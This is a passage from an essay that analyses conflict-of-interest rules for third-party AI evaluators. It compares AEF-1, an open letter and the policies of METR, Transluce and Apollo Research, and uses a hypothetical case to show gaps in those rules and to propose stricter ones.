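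Answering yes to that question counts as a disclosure and does not mean the evaluator has failed the standard. Of these clauses, only section 2.2 prohibits a tie outright. Otherwise, who must step aside under AEF-1 depends on each evaluator's own policy, and those policies differ a good deal.

### Money from developers

METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from people who work at frontier developers. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows both, as long as Transluce discloses them. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. The companies themselves gave it nothing, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

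METR's rule would therefore have cost Transluce more than a third of its income. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, after a year in which Anthropic's staff gave it five times as much as OpenAI's did. It refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits, so donors can't steer its work directly. But they can stop giving, and a reader could reasonably wonder whether Transluce would be as hard on Anthropic as on OpenAI.

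The published percentages help, but they leave out former employees, because Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for the developer when they gave the money. A donor who resigned from Anthropic in June, kept a large shareholding and gave some of the proceeds to Transluce in July would not be counted.

Apollo Research takes almost the opposite view from METR. It generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay a fair market price, because it thinks evaluation should become a normal industry. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome, and it refuses any other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. If the rule covered only organisations it already evaluates, a developer could make a generous gift in January and commission an evaluation in March.

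Apollo's approach has some merit. An evaluator with a contract can insist on payment whatever it finds, while one that works for free may see access as a favour. But a paid evaluator also has future income to lose. METR's rule avoids that problem as long as donors keep funding METR.

### METR's reasonable-person test

METR decides which conflicts matter by applying the reasonable-person test in its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes. Someone writes down the full details of the potential conflict and what the person concerned contributed to the assessment. METR then asks whether publishing this would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

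This turns independence in appearance into a procedure. It has an advantage over a checklist because nobody has to foresee every kind of tie. A former flatmate or business partner counts if an outsider would care. It also makes sense to ask what the person contributed. If a friend of an Anthropic engineer only checked the arithmetic, they had much less chance to bias the result than if they had written the conclusions.

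METR itself judges whether an outsider would object. People who share an office building and a social circle with developers' staff may find such friendships so normal that they can't imagine anyone objecting. The test also requires METR only to imagine that a tie is public, not to disclose it. If METR decides that the tie wouldn't bother a reasonable person, the public may never learn about it and have the chance to disagree.

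METR could show 200 outsiders a summary of an assessment, add an anonymous description of the conflicts for a random half, and compare how much the two groups trust the result. This would measure how the conflicts look, which is what the conflict-of-interest test is about, but not whether they biased anyone.

### The open letter of September 2026

In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations called on every frontier developer to embed outside evaluators. Their terms go well beyond the clauses of AEF-1 on conflicts:

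- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators, or have other significant commercial business with them.
- Evaluators should accept no payment or other reward that depends on their findings.
- Developers should embed several evaluators and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
- Developers should redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
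- Evaluators should have protection from retaliation over unflattering findings, including funding they can count on.

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September, the day the letter came out. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use Claude, which looks very much like other significant commercial business, so by the letter's standard Accenture should not be one of Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

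The limits on redaction would also change existing practice. The letter's list of acceptable reasons for redaction doesn't include commercial sensitivity alone, but one of the passages Anthropic redacted in March 2026 was only commercially sensitive.

Nobody enforces these rules. The letter's signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed as individuals. The letter calls for evaluators to have the same access as highly privileged employees and for findings to be made public, but two months later Transluce accepted OpenAI's limits on both. Transluce may have been right to take the best terms on offer, but if evaluators waive a minimum condition whenever a developer refuses it, they aren't treating it as a minimum.

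### Proposals for auditors and the EU's code

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules on jobs, with a cooling-off period for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Auditors would also have to disclose their financial relationships, including at least a lead auditor's shares in a developer and any contract that provides a material part of an auditor's revenue. Because disclosure doesn't remove these ties, the paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them depend less on the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a friendly auditor.

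In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers and evaluators agree on terms for access, independence and legal protection before the work begins. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redactions affect the conclusions. The developer would have to give the evaluator a reason for refusing any request for information.

They also suggest cooling-off periods, but to protect developers' secrets. A clause written for that purpose might stop an evaluator who had assessed Anthropic from joining Google, where she could pass on what she had learned. It might still let her join Anthropic, though the prospect of that job is more likely to have influenced her report.

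Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" carry out model evaluations. The developer is therefore the first to judge whether the evaluator it wants is independent, which is a problem if it wants a lenient one. The requirement's strictness depends on how regulators interpret "independent". The Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the question and published a report, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The report can guide regulators, but it isn't a rule.

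### An evaluator with almost every conflict

In December 2026, Bak-Coleman made up a case to show how much AEF-1 could miss. A brother and sister, Andy and Ann, start an AI company and ask their father to consider investing. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While Andy is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job there at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. Andy fears he will lose the job and any future evaluations unless his report is glowing. He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

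Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this. That seems right, but section 2.4 also imposes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. Ann's shares and her job offer are obviously relevant. If Andy didn't disclose them, he couldn't honestly claim to have followed AEF-1.

The AEF-1 checklist still matters because busy people tend to answer only the questions they are given. METR disclosed one evaluator's job talks with Anthropic even though no question covered them. But its checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report* does not mention that a contributor had recently worked at OpenAI.

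Bak-Coleman identifies five gaps, and four of them appear in Andy's case.

#### Recent jobs and job offers

AEF-1 covers only current employment, so it misses Andy, whose job at the company is either in the past or in the future. Adding "in the past two years, or in talks to do so" would fix this. Transluce's rule has a similar gap, since it automatically removes people who work for the developer but not those who recently left or have an offer. But Transluce also requires staff to report potential conflicts, so it could still take someone like Andy off the work.

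The open letter's ban on rewards that depend on findings would apply if Ann told Andy that the job required a good report, but she never does. Andy only suspects it, and a competent executive would have no reason to say so outright. A cooling-off period like the one Brundage and colleagues propose works better here, because nobody has to prove what Ann meant. A long enough one would have kept Andy from evaluating the company so soon after leaving it and from returning to it right afterward.

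#### Control by a competitor

The text of AEF-1 supports Bak-Coleman on the one gap that Andy's story leaves out, because section 2.2 covers only the developer under evaluation. The open letter's objection to ownership by any frontier AI company closes most of that gap. It is less clear whether a minority stake, such as the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire, counts as owning the evaluator.

#### Relatives

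AEF-1 mentions direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant, and Transluce uses the same list, which leaves out adult sisters, for its automatic recusals. Under Transluce's rule, Andy would automatically have to step aside if he gave a large block of shares to his wife, but not if he gave it to his sister Ann. He would also meet Anthropic's requirement that evaluators hold no equity in the company. METR's reasonable-person test works much better here, since hardly anyone would trust a report on a company that the author's sister partly owns.

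#### Future access

Disclosure does almost nothing about Andy's wish to be invited back, because nearly every evaluator has the same wish. The open letter's clause on retaliation comes closest to dealing with it, but a developer doesn't have to say why it hasn't renewed an arrangement. Adan and colleagues offer a more practical remedy. They suggest writing down the terms, length and renewal conditions of access, and making the arrangement last several years. Andy could then write this year's report without worrying about next year's access, at least until the term was nearly over.

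#### Donors with a stake in the developer

If Richard invests, he will own part of the company and pay for its evaluation. METR's ban on donations covers developers' employees but not their investors, so it wouldn't stop him. Transluce would treat his charity as an AI developer if the charity were affiliated with the company's work and largely the same people governed both, as with OpenAI and its foundation. An ordinary investor's charity wouldn't meet that definition.

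A rule on donors needs a threshold, because anyone with a pension fund probably owns some Google shares indirectly. Evaluators could name every donor who provides more than 5% of an evaluator's income and directly holds shares in a developer it evaluates. Transluce's policy already defines the difference between direct holdings and diversified funds.

Bak-Coleman also criticizes how the Forum wrote the standard. AEF-1 is about 19 pages, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals use is about one, though the comparison is a little unfair because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and roughly a third are to the drafters' own work. The complaint about references is a good one, because medical journals had settled years earlier that recent jobs count as conflicts of interest.

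People involved with the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing him to AEF-1, which led him to write the second. As of 5 December, two days after the second post, the Forum had made no known public reply to it.

### How the rules compare

In this table, "general duty" means that the rules require evaluators to disclose or deal with conflicts of interest but don't name the particular conflict. Apollo's column covers only its published rules.

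| Threat | AEF-1 | Open letter | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's money or control | Prohibits control | Prohibits ownership and other significant business | Takes no company money | Requires disclosure of funding | Accepts fees, prohibits other grants and investments |
| Competitor's money or control | Requires disclosure of equity | Prohibits ownership and other significant business | Takes no company money | Requires disclosure of funding | Prohibits grants and investments if it also evaluates the competitor |
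| Recent job or job offer | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | Recusal if it counts as a financial interest |
| Sibling with shares | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | Recusal if it counts as a financial interest |
| Hope of future access | General duty | Prohibits retaliation | General duty | General duty | No clause |
| Donor with shares in the developer | General duty | General duty | General duty | General duty | No clause |

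Most of the outright bans are in the top two rows, partly because money is easier to define than friendship or hope. But a general duty works only if the person with the conflict recognises and admits it, and Andy had strong reasons not to.

### Why disclosure may not be enough

Even if Andy had disclosed everything, the disclosure might not have helped. In Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's coin-jar experiment, warning listeners about the advisers' payments led the advisers to raise their estimates by about $4 a jar, so listeners had to subtract an extra $4 to do as well as they would have without the warning.

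Readers of an AI evaluation have a harder task than those listeners, who could at least tell which way the advice was biased. The disclosure that one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic is a good reason to be less certain of METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, but it doesn't show whether to adjust the estimate up or down. Anthropic might have liked a high number because it would impress investors, or a low one because it would worry regulators less.

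Transluce's policy is to disclose relevant conflicts when it publishes its results, and METR discloses unmitigated ones in its reports. By then, replacing a person with a conflict means redoing their work. Readers can't hire another evaluator, and they usually can't see the evidence. Before the work starts, evaluators could instead send a list of conflicts to someone with the power to object, such as a regulator or another evaluator. They would need to update the list if someone on the team received a job offer during the work.

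It would also help if evaluators' reports relied less on their discretion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. An evaluator with a conflict of interest can still deliberately give the wrong answer, but a verdict on a specific claim is harder to bias than a general impression of how safe a company is.

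The Forum could fix much of AEF-1 with a few prohibitions. Nobody should evaluate a developer while discussing a job there, within two years of working there, or while a parent, sibling, partner or child works there or owns a significant amount of its shares. These rules would have taken Andy off the evaluation before Ann made her offer. But Andy runs the organisation, so his staff would still have been judging his sister's company while he decided their pay. AEF-1 should also require the whole organisation to turn down the work when its head has such a conflict.
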